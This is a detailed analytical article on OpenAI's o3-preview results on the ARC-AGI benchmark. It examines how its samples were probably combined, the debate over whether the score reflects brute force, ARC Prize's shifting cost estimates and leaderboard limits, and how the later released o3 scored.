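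The main alternative is a scoring model, which reads each attempt, estimates how likely it is to be right and ranks the answers. It can pick a correct grid that appeared only once in 1,024 attempts, but it can also pick a wrong one that looks convincing. OpenAI had tried both methods on o1, using the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt per question, 83 percent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. Some of the last gain may come from the larger number of attempts. *Learning to Reason Across* (2025) describes another option, a small language model that reads the whole set of attempts and writes a final answer. In the programming contest, OpenAI instead generated 1,024 solutions per problem with o3 and submitted the 50 on which the model had used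 the most computing.

OpenAI has not said how it combined o3's samples on ARC, and ARC Prize's report does not explain it either. Lambert and Mitchell both assumed a vote. Lambert based this on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI's o1 pro worked that way. A commenter in the forum thread *o3*, who had first been sure that o3 generated a tree of thoughts, later repeated the majority vote as a rumour and added that nobody had really confirmed it. A vote is the most likely method. If OpenAI instead used a scoring model, Chollet was right that o3-preview had an evaluator, even if it only ranked finished answers and never guided a search.

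The commenter also reasoned that, if o3 voted, each attempt must have had quite a low chance of solving the puzzles that o3 got right only with 1,024 samples. That is probably true of some of them. But o3 can also fail a puzzle at six samples through bad luck when each attempt has a 30 percent chance of solving it, as in the example above, and the published scores are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

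### Why six samples cannot explain the score

Whatever the method, choosing among samples can account for only a small part of o3-preview's lead over o1. With six samples, o3-preview scored 75.7 percent, against 35 percent for o1 at its high setting. A vote among 64 attempts had raised o1's score by nine points on the AIME and by less than one point on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, so a vote among six could hardly add forty points on ARC.

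In theory, a perfect scoring model could do more. If o1 had a 35 percent chance of solving each puzzle, at least one of six independent attempts would be right 92 percent of the time, and the scoring model would pick it. The real figure would be lower because puzzles vary in difficulty, and a model that nearly always fails on a puzzle will usually fail six times in a row. Greenblatt's system gives a more realistic idea of what selection can do. Its check was much more reliable than a model's score, but it still needed about 2,000 programs per puzzle to reach 43 percent.

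o3-preview's own scores suggest the same thing. If the gain of about 1.6 points per doubling also held below six samples, a single attempt would have scored about 72 percent. The first few extra samples may well be worth more than later ones, so the true figure could be lower, but it would have to be far lower to bring o3-preview down to o1's level.

Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better individual attempts. These were longer than o1's, and McAleese said o3 was trained with more reinforcement learning. Lambert thought OpenAI had probably also started from a base model two to five times as large, because that would fit the prices ARC Prize first reported. Training on public ARC puzzles may have helped too. The published results are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

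## The brute-force objection

Critics often called the o3-preview result brute force, but they did not all mean the same thing. The term can mean trying every answer blindly, taking many samples from a model that already guesses well, or spending far more on a puzzle than a person needs to. o3-preview cannot have worked by blind trial, and it did spend more than a person would. The remaining disagreement is about how much of its score came from repeated sampling and whether the expense should count against it.

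### Why blind trial is impossible

A ten-by-ten grid has 100 cells, and each can be any of ten colours, so there are 10^100 ways to fill it in. o3-preview made at most 1,024 attempts. Even on a three-by-three grid, which has a billion possible fillings, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about once in a million puzzles. The solver would also have no way to identify the right guess, because it can test a rule against the example pairs, but not a finished answer.

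Searching through rules is more practical, and the entries in the 2020 contest together solved 49 percent of the private puzzles, mostly in this way. But ARC Prize estimated in September 2024 that beating the test by search would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. o3-preview used too few tokens to try that many. If it needed only 100 tokens to state and check a rule, roughly the number needed to write out one grid of median size, the 335,000 tokens it used per puzzle at the low-compute setting would cover about 3,000 rules. The 57 million tokens it used at the high-compute setting would cover fewer than 600,000.

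Mitchell had used the phrase "brute-force compute" on Bluesky to describe the 1,024 samples. She took it back in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* because the language model generates each attempt intelligently. She preferred "heuristic search", in which a method better than chance selects the candidates to consider. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched this way, judging positions with a formula written by people.

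### More than a person needs

The complaint about expense is correct. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. It estimated that o3-preview cost several times that at the low-compute setting and thousands of dollars at the high one. Chollet acknowledged the expense but, in the same report, denied that the scores were "just the result of applying brute force compute".

ARC Prize had also set a stricter standard three months earlier, in its post on o1. It wrote that a system might look intelligent if it eventually finds the right answer, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first". It said people see a handful of possible solutions and check them. The high-compute run does badly by this standard. The low-compute run, with six attempts, looks much better. But *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post by an OpenAI employee who did not work on the o-series, describes o3 as repeatedly brainstorming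 solutions and testing them in its own thoughts until one works. It sometimes considered giving up or guessing. A single attempt of 56,000 tokens could therefore include dozens of discarded ideas.

The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because the model received the puzzles as rows of digits. The same employee doubted that most people could solve them in that form. The difficulty of that format helps explain why the model needed so much text, but it doesn't reduce the cost of generating it.

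### Pfister and Jud: the wrong kind of test

The most detailed version of the objection came in January 2025 from Pfister and Jud, two researchers at Lab42, a Swiss institute that had hosted the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that o3's score is little evidence of intelligence because ARC-AGI can be solved by "massive trialling" of combinations of known operations.

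They start from Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. They define a skill as the ability to achieve a specific goal under known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create new skills for previously unknown conditions. An agent is more intelligent if it can achieve more varied goals, in more varied worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. Skills can replace intelligence wherever the conditions are known in advance, so a high score is evidence of intelligence only if the solver could not have relied on skills.

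This definition is broader than Chollet's. He builds human core knowledge into his test, whereas Pfister and Jud regard that knowledge as one more set of assumptions. They cite the No Free Lunch theorems, in which David Wolpert and William Macready showed that no algorithm beats any other on average across all possible optimisation problems. An algorithm can do better only by assuming some regularity, and only on problems that have it. The more it assumes, the more efficient it becomes on problems that fit its assumptions and the worse it does on the rest. Pfister and Jud want intelligence to depend on as few such assumptions as possible. They do not say how to measure efficiency or variety, so nobody can calculate a score for o3 from their definition.

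Pfister and Jud first argue that a small, finite set of operations can express all the core knowledge in ARC-AGI. Michael Hodel, for example, has written a programming language of this kind for the puzzles. A solver then only has to select the right operations and combine them. Pfister and Jud call this exploitation, the search for the best solution within a given description of the problem. They contrast it with exploration, the often harder task of finding a useful description.

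Even a small set of operations can still require a large search. With 150 operations, there are about 3 million possible sequences of three steps and 11 trillion of six. Programming is also hard, even though every computer program is a combination of a few basic instructions. Pfister and Jud also weaken their own claim by observing in a footnote that Chollet's list of core knowledge is incomplete. It leaves out logical operations such as AND and OR, and it is unclear whether it includes whatever can be derived from it, such as multiplication or even prime numbers.

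OpenAI also gave o3 no list of operations in the prompt, although it had trained the model on 300 of the puzzles. The model had to work out from rows of digits which cells formed an object, which is a kind of exploration. An experiment with OpenAI's smaller o1-mini suggests that this can be the hard part. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Bober-Irizar enlarged the grids of 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved at the first try, and the model solved only 8 of the larger versions. A program that combined ready-made grid operations should not have had this trouble, because the same combination usually works at any size. The result doesn't prove that o3, a stronger model, worked the same way, but it does not look like the behaviour Pfister and Jud describe.

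They argue more convincingly that a solver can check its rule before submitting anything. A rule that fails on an example pair is wrong, and the solver can discard it without penalty. Many real problems allow only one or a few tries. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driving mistake can cause a serious accident. A robot can rehearse in a simulation only if its programmers already know enough about the situation to simulate it.

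This does limit what anyone can infer from an ARC-AGI score about work outside the test. Later contests support the point, as Chollet and colleagues call refinement, which depends on feedback about each candidate, the defining theme of 2025. But people also check their ideas against the examples, and the puzzles would be unfair if they couldn't. Pfister and Jud themselves accept that unrestricted trial works well in mathematics. Brute force differs from ordinary problem-solving in the number of ideas the solver has to try before one fits.

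Pfister and Jud's argument therefore depends on showing that o3 really used massive trialling, and this is its weakest step. They cite o3's cost and quote Chollet's statement that its search "has to explore an enormous number of paths through program space". Chollet had introduced that account as speculation, and later evidence has mostly favoured the simpler theory that o3 was one model run many times. If OpenAI chose the answers by majority vote, the 1,024 attempts did not use the feature that Pfister and Jud criticise, because a vote compares the answers with one another, not with the examples. Any checking against the examples would have taken place inside each chain of thought. Pfister and Jud also mention the score of 75.7 percent at the low-compute setting without explaining how six attempts could amount to massive trialling.

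They conclude that o3 performed well because its knowledge and computing resources together allowed an effective search, not because it was intelligent. But if intelligence is a matter of degree and includes efficiency, as they define it, a system that solves new puzzles at great expense still has some intelligence, though a low degree of it. They grant that systems based on language models seem to have some capacity for abstraction and reasoning, but consider it unreliable. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024 to support this, none of which tested o3.

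As a replacement, they propose a test set in randomly generated worlds that the AI system has never seen. The system might have to build housing for astronauts on a simulated Mars, or produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. It would get only one try in each world, which would prevent massive trialling across repeated runs. The test would also lose the comparison with humans that made ARC-AGI interesting, since people may not be able to understand some of these worlds.

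### Ord: what a straight line means

The philosopher Toby Ord reached a more cautious conclusion in the essay on log-scale charts that Forethought published the same month. He focused less on the puzzles than on how o3's score rose with the amount of computing it used.

Suppose the score forms a straight line on such a chart:

score = a + b × log₂(compute)

Here b is the number of points gained each time the compute doubles. Turning the formula round gives

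compute = 2^((score − a) ÷ b)

so the cost rises exponentially with the score. For o3-preview on the Semi-Private set, b was about 1.6. If the line were straight, every ten extra points would multiply the compute by nearly 80.

Ord calls exponentially rising cost "the characteristic signature of brute force" because it usually results from trying the same basic approach over and over. He adds that it does not prove brute force, since even refined methods sometimes require exponentially more work. In chess programs, for example, the work grows exponentially with the number of moves they look ahead, even with alpha-beta pruning, a clever technique for skipping lines of play that cannot affect the decision.

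He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because otherwise it probably would not have taken so long to develop. This is a weak argument, as he seems to have known. His main claim was that the published charts could not settle the question, particularly because OpenAI and ARC Prize had never compared o1 and o3 at the same cost.

Ord also said that a higher ceiling or a steeper slope would impress him more than a shift of the whole curve to the left. Such a shift means that the same score costs less by some constant factor, which he did not consider great progress for a method with exponential costs. An old system might level off at 40 percent however much was spent on it, while one with a higher ceiling might reach 80. Alpha-beta pruning is an example of a steeper slope, since it roughly halves the exponent in the computation a chess program needs and so doubles the slope.

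### What repeated sampling does

Ord took his example of real brute force from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. Over much of the range, coverage rose in a nearly straight line when attempts were plotted on a logarithmic axis, like OpenAI's results for o1. The shape of the curve alone therefore cannot distinguish a reasoning model from an ordinary one that gets many tries.

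But high coverage is only useful if the correct attempt can be identified. Programming tests and proof checkers can do this, but nothing comparable existed for the mathematics questions. When Brown and colleagues chose answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, making more than about 100 attempts brought almost no further benefit. A correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts adds to coverage but does not win a vote. For a small Llama model on one set of mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any selection method was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

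OpenAI most likely used a vote for o3-preview, in which case the extra samples only made an existing ability more reliable. In an analysis for ARC Prize, Knoop similarly writes that customers can now pay more for greater accuracy and reliability. The study by Brown and colleagues also makes it more plausible that o3-preview's score levelled off long before 1,024 samples, though they tested much weaker models on different problems. If OpenAI instead used a good scoring model, it could have picked out rare correct answers, and the charge of brute force would be more justified at the high-compute setting.

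Repeated sampling also cannot help a model that never produces a right answer. The Pythia family of small open models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Chollet made a similar claim about GPT-4 when he wrote that more compute could not have got it to o3's results.

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) partly tests that claim. Greenblatt reported 50 percent on a sample of 100 public puzzles, using about 8,000 programs per puzzle and three submissions. His verified score on the Semi-Private set was 43 percent. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, so extra compute helped an older model considerably, at least when its programs could be run on the examples. But he estimated that 70 percent would take around 2 million programs per puzzle, even on an assumption he called dubious. o3-preview scored 82.8 percent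 on the full public set with six samples. Chollet was right in practice, though Greenblatt's results leave open whether vastly more compute would eventually have been enough.

Even in Greenblatt's system, better guesses helped far more than extra ones. He gave GPT-4o the output of its most promising programs and had it try to correct them, which raised the score from 37 to 50 percent. Without this step, he would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50 percent with his best prompt, and 1.5 million with his plainest one. He also pointed out that choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work. The model's guesses must already be close to the right program, which he took as evidence that the model learns something from the examples.

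The slope of o3-preview's curve is less impressive. GPT-4o gained 3 points per doubling and o3-preview only 1.6, but o3-preview was much closer to 100 percent, where gains are harder. The ratio of solved to unsolved puzzles allows a fairer comparison. Each doubling raised it by about 12 percent for o3-preview and by about 15 percent for GPT-4o when it was solving around 30 percent of the puzzles. Both figures are rough, and the two systems chose their answers differently, but the figures don't show the steeper slope that Ord was looking for.

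The large change was in the position of the curve. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern within families of models, where the curves had similar slopes but those of better models lay further to the left. Ord is right that a small shift of this kind is unremarkable, but this one was large. Assuming each of Greenblatt's programs took 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning before it, 2 million of them would use about 2 billion tokens per puzzle. o3-preview used fewer than 300,000 on the public set and scored higher. A gap of several thousand times separates a method people can use from one they can't, even if the costs of both rise exponentially. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's training on ARC puzzles, and it reflects progress since GPT-4o, not since o1.

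### A fair comparison with o1

Ord wanted companies to plot their old and new models over overlapping ranges of compute, preferably with curves for brute force and for people on the same chart. Fifteen attempts per puzzle by o1 at its high setting would have used about as many tokens as o3-preview's low-compute run. They would have cost roughly $20 per puzzle, or $2,000 for the Semi-Private set, which is well within the leaderboard's limit. The testers would have had to choose answers the same way for both models, and ideally they would have included a version of o3 without the ARC training.

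The closest result to such a run comes from o1 pro, which reportedly votes among parallel answers. Interconnects lists its score as roughly 50 percent. We don't know how many tokens o1 pro used, so we can't say how much of the remaining gap to o3-preview more compute would have closed.

The olympiad results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* allow a closer comparison, though in a different field. o3 beat the specialised version of o1 on the same six problems with far fewer attempts, so the number of attempts cannot explain its lead. OpenAI did not report the number of tokens, so longer attempts might still explain it.

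OpenAI could have answered much of the objection without running o3-preview again. Brown and colleagues drew their curves by taking random groups of different sizes from the attempts they already had. OpenAI could do the same with o3-preview's 1,024 answers to each puzzle to fill in the missing part of its curve. It could also count the puzzles on which at least one of the 1,024 answers was right. If that number were much higher than the number o3-preview solved, the model would have been finding correct answers by luck, and its selection method would have been failing to pick them. OpenAI has published neither result.

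## What the runs cost: three price bases for the same tokens

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so it never had a price. ARC Prize estimates what the test runs would have cost a customer by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model, and it has used three different models. The token counts have stayed the same, at about 335,000 per puzzle for the low-compute setting and 57 million for the high one. The estimated cost of one puzzle at the high setting rose from about $3,400 to $34,000, then fell to $4,560.

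| Date of estimate | Model whose price ARC Prize used | Price per million tokens | Low compute (0.335 million tokens per puzzle) | High compute (57 million tokens per puzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

At any of these prices, the high-compute run cost 170 times as much as the low-compute one, because both used the same model and so had the same price per token. At $80 per million tokens, the low-compute run cost about $35 for each puzzle it solved and the high-compute run about $5,200. The high-compute run cost $453,000 more and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

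### o1's price and the missing figure

The first version of ARC Prize's results put the cost of the low-compute run on the Semi-Private set at $2,012, or $20 a puzzle. The run used 33.5 million tokens, which works out to $60 per million, the price OpenAI charged for o1's output. According to Interconnects, ARC Prize had worked directly with OpenAI to get these estimates, and o3's eventual price was very likely to differ.

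ARC Prize gave no cost for the high-compute run because OpenAI had not yet settled o3's pricing. It did disclose that the run used about 172 times as much computing as the low-compute run, and multiplying that run's $20 a puzzle by 172 gives $3,440. It also published a chart from which readers could estimate the cost by eye, though $3,400 and $5,000 are very close together on its logarithmic axis. Ord's January essay for Forethought put the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle, the forum thread *o3* at $4,000, and Lambert at about $5,000. Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Latest AI Can Cost More Than $1,000 Per Query*, said only "well over $1,000".

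Such an error can spread to other estimates. Lambert divided $5,000 by o1's price, got about 80 million tokens per puzzle, and inferred that each of the 1,024 attempts averaged about 78,000 tokens. The real average was 56,000. He said in a footnote that he had rounded the cost up when reading the chart. He added the correct token count to his article once he noticed that ARC Prize had published it.

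Multiplying by 172 also overstates the cost of the high-compute run on the Public Evaluation set. The low-compute run cost $6,677 at o1's price, which Willison multiplied by 172 to estimate $1.15 million for the high-compute run. But the high-compute run used only about 86 times as many tokens, so the published token count gives $570,000.

### o1-pro's price and the $30,000 headlines

On 24 March 2025, the day it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize changed the price it assumed for o3-preview from o1's to o1-pro's, which was ten times as high. The assumed price now mattered more because ARC Prize had also decided to report efficiency alongside every score from then on. It started with cost as the measure of efficiency because cost was "the most directly comparable between human and AI" performance.

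Knoop explained the change to TechCrunch, saying he thought o1-pro was "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of inference compute involved. He said that it was still only a proxy, and that the leaderboard would label o3 as a preview until OpenAI announced a price.

This reason is not very convincing, because the token count already reflects most of the extra computing. The average attempt works out to the same length in both settings, so ARC Prize's totals evidently include all 6 or 1,024 attempts. A higher price per token would make sense if each token took more computing to produce, as it does in a larger model. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter (an adjustable number in the model that is used for that token). Lambert thought o3's base model might be larger than o1's, but only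 two to five times larger.

o1-pro may also have been expensive for a different reason. It reportedly takes a vote among several parallel attempts, and Lambert guessed that customers might get up to ten. If OpenAI billed for only one of these attempts and raised the price to cover the rest, then applying that price to all of o3-preview's attempts would count the repetition twice. This is a conjecture about OpenAI's billing, but it would fit a price ten times that of o1.

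TechCrunch reported that the estimate for the high-compute setting had risen from about $3,000 to possibly $30,000 a puzzle. Other outlets repeated the second number, which is ten times an already rounded-down figure. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* both use the phrase "up to $30,000", which is too low even at the assumed price, because the full calculation gives $34,200.

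Sherwood News also described the sum as $30,000 "of computation", although it was an estimate of what OpenAI might charge, not what it had spent. The Tom's Guide headline could easily give the impression that an ordinary request to o3 would cost this much, but the estimate applied only to 1,024 attempts at a single puzzle, a setting OpenAI had chosen for a test. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* understated the cost, multiplying $200 by 172 and getting $3,400 instead of $34,400.

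### Ord's reassessment

On 2 April 2025, Ord (2025) reported in a thread on X that o3's price had risen tenfold. He had argued in January that o3's cost made its score less impressive than it looked, and many people had replied that the price would soon fall.

On the December chart, o3-preview had seemed to do better for its cost than o1, though Ord had considered the evidence weak. At the new, much higher cost, it was "barely above the o1 trend", and he thought its training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the small lead that remained. He was therefore less impressed by the step from o1 to o3, and more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model that did clearly better than the trend at about a thousandth of the compute.

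How far o3-preview stood above the trend depends on which o1 scores are used. A line extended through o1's livestream scores reaches 49 percent at the old price of $20 and 64 percent at the new price of $200, so the new price cuts o3-preview's lead from 27 points to 12. A line through the o1 scores that ARC Prize published later reaches about 70 percent at $20 and 100 percent at $200, which puts o3-preview slightly above the trend at the old price and far below it at the new one. Neither line is a reliable guide, because o1 was probably levelling off already.

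Ord's conclusion also depended on the new price being right. Between December and April, ARC Prize changed only its assumption about what o3-preview's tokens cost. The models, the number of tokens o3-preview had used and the assumed price of o1's tokens all stayed the same. Ord was right to revise his view if each of o3-preview's tokens really took ten times as much computing. But if o1-pro's price mostly reflected parallel attempts or a large profit margin, the new price made the comparison with o1 less fair.

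Later in 2025 ARC Prize cut the assumed price to $80, which put o3-preview at $27 a puzzle, almost back where it was on the original chart. The evidence again best supports Ord's view from January that o3 was probably better than o1 for the same cost, but that the published data could not establish it.

### The change to o3-pro's price

When ARC Prize adopted o1-pro's price, it promised to revise the figures again once OpenAI announced an official price for o3. OpenAI put o3 on sale three weeks later, but the figures based on o1-pro remained for almost eight months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) suggests a reason. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that the o3 on sale was a different model from o3-preview and had less inference compute available, so its price may not have reflected what the December runs cost.

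On 10 December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, the more expensive version of the released o3. Its note gives the new price, $80 per million tokens, but no reason for choosing it. Presumably o3-pro was the closest thing to o3-preview that customers had been able to buy. But the price was from 2025, and the test was run in 2024. Ord had warned in his thread that prices only four months after the test were not necessarily a good estimate of what it had cost.

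ARC Prize used the new figure almost immediately. In a statement that Willison quotes, it compared o3's 88 percent at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle with the 90.5 percent that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had just scored at $11.64, and called this a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year. If o3's tokens were priced at o1-pro's rate, the improvement would be about 2,900-fold, and at o1's rate about 290-fold. ARC Prize did not pick the most flattering number, but it still compared a guessed cost for o3 with a real price for GPT-5.2 Pro.

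Not all of the published figures changed. The table in ARC Prize's December 2024 report now gives three of its four costs at $80 per million tokens, but the low-compute run on the Public Evaluation set is still listed at $66,772, or $167 a puzzle. That is the o1-pro price. At $80 the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 a puzzle. Anyone who relies on the table will conclude that the same setting cost six times as much per puzzle on the public set as on the Semi-Private one, when it actually used fewer tokens. (The difference between the table's $26 for a Semi-Private puzzle and the $27 in the text below it is only rounding. The exact figure is $26.80.)

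*ARC-AGI-2*, in a version dated January 2026, still estimates the cost at $200 a puzzle for low compute and $20,000 for high compute. The low-compute figure is based on o1-pro's price, which ARC Prize had stopped using the month before. The high-compute figure implies a price of about $350 per million tokens, which matches none of the three prices. It is 100 times the low-compute figure, although the high-compute setting used about 170 times as many tokens.

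### The $10,000 limit

When ARC Prize introduced its public leaderboard in 2024, it specified "no enforced compute limits, enforced cost limit". The same run can therefore pass or fail the cost limit depending on which price the organisers assume.

The high-compute run exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run at all three prices. Even at o1's price, it cost $342,000 for the 100 Semi-Private puzzles, 34 times the limit. Ord said it was left off the revised chart because of a $10,000 limit per task, but the limit applies to a whole run.

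The low-compute run's cost is closer to the limit. The table compares it with both versions of the rule. The current version covers a single run on a semi-private set, while the original covered that set and the public one together.

| Price per million tokens | Semi-Private set alone | Semi-Private and Public Evaluation sets together |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1) | $2,010 | $8,700 |
| $600 (o1-pro) | $20,100 | $86,900 |
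| $80 (o3-pro) | $2,680 | $11,600 |

At the December 2024 estimate of $60 per million tokens, the o3-preview run qualified under both the original rule and the current one. At o3-pro's price it qualifies only under the current rule, and at o1-pro's price it qualifies under neither. The original rule required a price below about $69 per million tokens. OpenAI helped supply the $60 estimate, so it had some influence over whether its own result counted. That doesn't mean the estimate was dishonest, since $60 was o1's actual price and the run would qualify under the current rule at any price up to about $300.

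After the March 2025 revision, ARC Prize said in a note beneath its chart that it showed only systems that had cost less than $10,000 to run, and that o3 at high compute was "notably missing" for this reason. But the low-compute run stayed on the chart at about $200 a puzzle, or about $20,000 for 100 puzzles, which is twice the stated limit. A month later ARC Prize still described the low-compute run as having been eligible for the leaderboard, which was true only at the price it had assumed in December.

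The low-compute run later disappeared from the chart too. Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* preserves a copy of the ARC-AGI-1 chart from 19 March 2026 that plots the released o3 and o3-pro at three settings each, but not o3-preview. Cost cannot explain the run's removal, because by then it was again well within the current limit. ARC Prize reserves the right to take old models off the list. A footnote to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* about an estimated ARC-AGI-2 score still mentioned o1-pro pricing in September 2026.

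### What a list price measures

ARC Prize calculates costs from the retail price per million tokens, not from a company's margin or what it spends to provide the service. This is sensible for a product on sale, because anyone can look up the price and check the calculation, and the resulting cost is what a customer would pay for the same result.

None of the dollar figures, however, can show how much hardware or energy the runs used. A retail price combines the cost of chips and electricity with whatever the company adds for profit, research and spare capacity. The company can also change the price without altering the model, or sell below cost to attract customers. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for o1. If the two models were of similar size, as some outsiders suspected, the price difference is a poor guide to the difference in computing. OpenAI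 has not released the computing costs of the o3-preview runs and did not immediately respond when Sherwood News asked for comment.

The token count is more dependable because it measures what the model produced, not what the tokens were priced at, so it was the same in December 2025 as on the day of the test. It is also enough to compare o3-preview's two settings, since the same model produced all the tokens. Ord used it in his thread to point out that o3-preview wrote about 43 million words per puzzle at the high-compute setting, nearly as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

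Tokens are less useful for comparing different models. A token from a model with five times as many active parameters takes about five times as much computing, so o3-preview may have used more computing than o1 even for a text of the same length. Outsiders can't convert tokens into computing because OpenAI has not published the size of either model. Plotting scores against tokens would still have been better than plotting them against a borrowed price, because o3-preview would not have moved on the chart by a factor of ten in March and most of the way back in December.

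### What a person costs

ARC Prize paid its human solvers about $5 a puzzle, and Ord's January essay put the cost of an untrained person at $3. LeGris and colleagues paid most of their Mechanical Turk participants about $2 a puzzle. Participants solved about 60 percent of the harder puzzles, so each correct answer on those cost about $3.30, close to Ord's figure.

At o3-pro's price, o3-preview's low-compute setting cost five to nine times as much per puzzle as a person, and the high-compute setting 900 to 1,500 times as much. At o1-pro's price, the low-compute setting cost 40 to 67 times as much as a person. Mechanical Turk workers were less accurate than o3-preview, so cost per correct answer is a fairer comparison. On the public puzzles, a correct answer cost $3.30 from the Mechanical Turk workers and about $27 from o3-preview at low compute, about eight times as much. ARC Prize also noted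 that a person uses only a few cents' worth of energy on a puzzle, and Ord said his ten-year-old could solve one in about four minutes.

The human cost also depends on what is counted. In March 2025 The Decoder compared o3's $200 a puzzle with $17 for people. These figures were for ARC-AGI-2, whose testers received $115 to $150 to attend a session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to Data Phoenix, ARC Prize thought the true human cost was $2 to $5 and reported $17 only to match how it had collected its data. So ARC Prize used high estimates for both people and o3, which partly offset each other in the comparison.

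Ord used the gap between o3's price of $3,000 a puzzle and a person's $3 to predict how long o3's result would take to become affordable. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that computing was getting 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together these lower costs about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. At o1-pro's price, the same calculation gives almost seven. Costs fell far faster than either prediction. GPT-5.2 Pro beat o3-preview's top score within a year at $11.64 a puzzle, about four times Ord's price for a person.

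## The released o3 and the effect of training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Six days later, ARC Prize reported that it had solved 41 percent of the Semi-Private set at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort, it failed to answer most of the puzzles. The released model was far cheaper to run than o3-preview but scored lower. OpenAI said that, unlike o3-preview, the released model had not been trained directly on ARC puzzles. The new scores were therefore relevant to a dispute, ongoing since December, about how much that training had raised o3-preview's scores.

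### Low and medium effort

At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles. ARC Prize marks missing answers as wrong, so o3's score of 53 percent is a minimum. If it had solved all seven missing puzzles, it would have scored 60 percent. It solved 57 percent of the puzzles it answered, and the missing ones were probably harder than average, so o3 would most likely have scored between 53 and 57 percent on a complete run.

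This was still the best result ARC Prize had seen from any publicly available model. But it was 23 percentage points below the 75.7 percent that o3-preview had scored with six samples. That gap is more than three times the combined standard error, too large to be due to chance.

### Why 82 percent at high effort was not a score

At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right, which is about 30 puzzles. Its true score could have been anywhere from about 30 percent, if it had solved none of the other 63, to about 93 percent, if it had solved them all. The lower figure, which is what marking the missing answers as wrong would have given, is well below the score at low effort. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard and asked people not to report the result.

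The 82 percent was almost certainly too high, because the puzzles that received answers were not a random selection. Harder puzzles tend to need longer chains of thought, and requests that took too long timed out. ARC Prize found three signs of this. Answers that came back early were more often right than those that came back late. Wrong answers tended to use more tokens than right ones. Models with less computing had also tended to fail the puzzles that never received an answer.

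Mike Knoop said that the high-effort test had used up a budget of more than $50,000, with fewer than half the puzzles returning any result. "We really tried!" he added, in a post quoted by Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*. (Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is a persistent critic of OpenAI.)

According to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published around June 2025, the cause was that the organization's testing software used only "synchronous" requests, which keep a connection open until the whole answer is ready. Long answers broke the connection. OpenAI had since begun to offer a "background mode" for such cases.

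### The complete runs

By then ARC Prize had a full set of answers at high effort, and o3 scored 60.8 percent at a cost of 50 cents a puzzle. If it again solved the 30 or so puzzles it had solved in April, it must have solved about half of the 63 that had timed out. That is far below the 82 percent it got right among the puzzles it answered in April, so those partial results were misleading. The same thing happened with o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o3. At high effort, it got 89 percent of 29 answered puzzles right in April but scored 58.7 percent on its complete run.

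The released o3 can be set beside the full version of o1, which ARC Prize had tested at the same three named settings.

| Reasoning effort | o1 | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.5% | 41% |
| Medium | 31% | 53% |
| High | 35% | 60.8% |

o3 scored 20 to 26 points higher than o1 at every effort setting. "Medium" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in both models, but o3 at low effort also beat o1 at high effort, so a mismatch in settings can't explain the whole lead.

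o3-pro scored 59.3 percent at high effort and cost $4.16 a puzzle. It cost eight times as much as o3 and solved one or two fewer puzzles, a difference that means nothing on a set of 100. Whatever the extra money paid for, it made no measurable difference on this test.

Marcus took the April results as proof that the December score "doesn’t readily replicate". Nobody could buy a model that reproduced the score, but a failed replication normally means getting a different result from the same experiment, and OpenAI had already confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. ARC Prize had run the December test, on puzzles it had not published. Marcus also suggested that the released o3 might be no better than a system from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT, which he credited with 61 percent. That score was for the public puzzles, and the system scored only 47.5 percent on the Semi-Private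 set.

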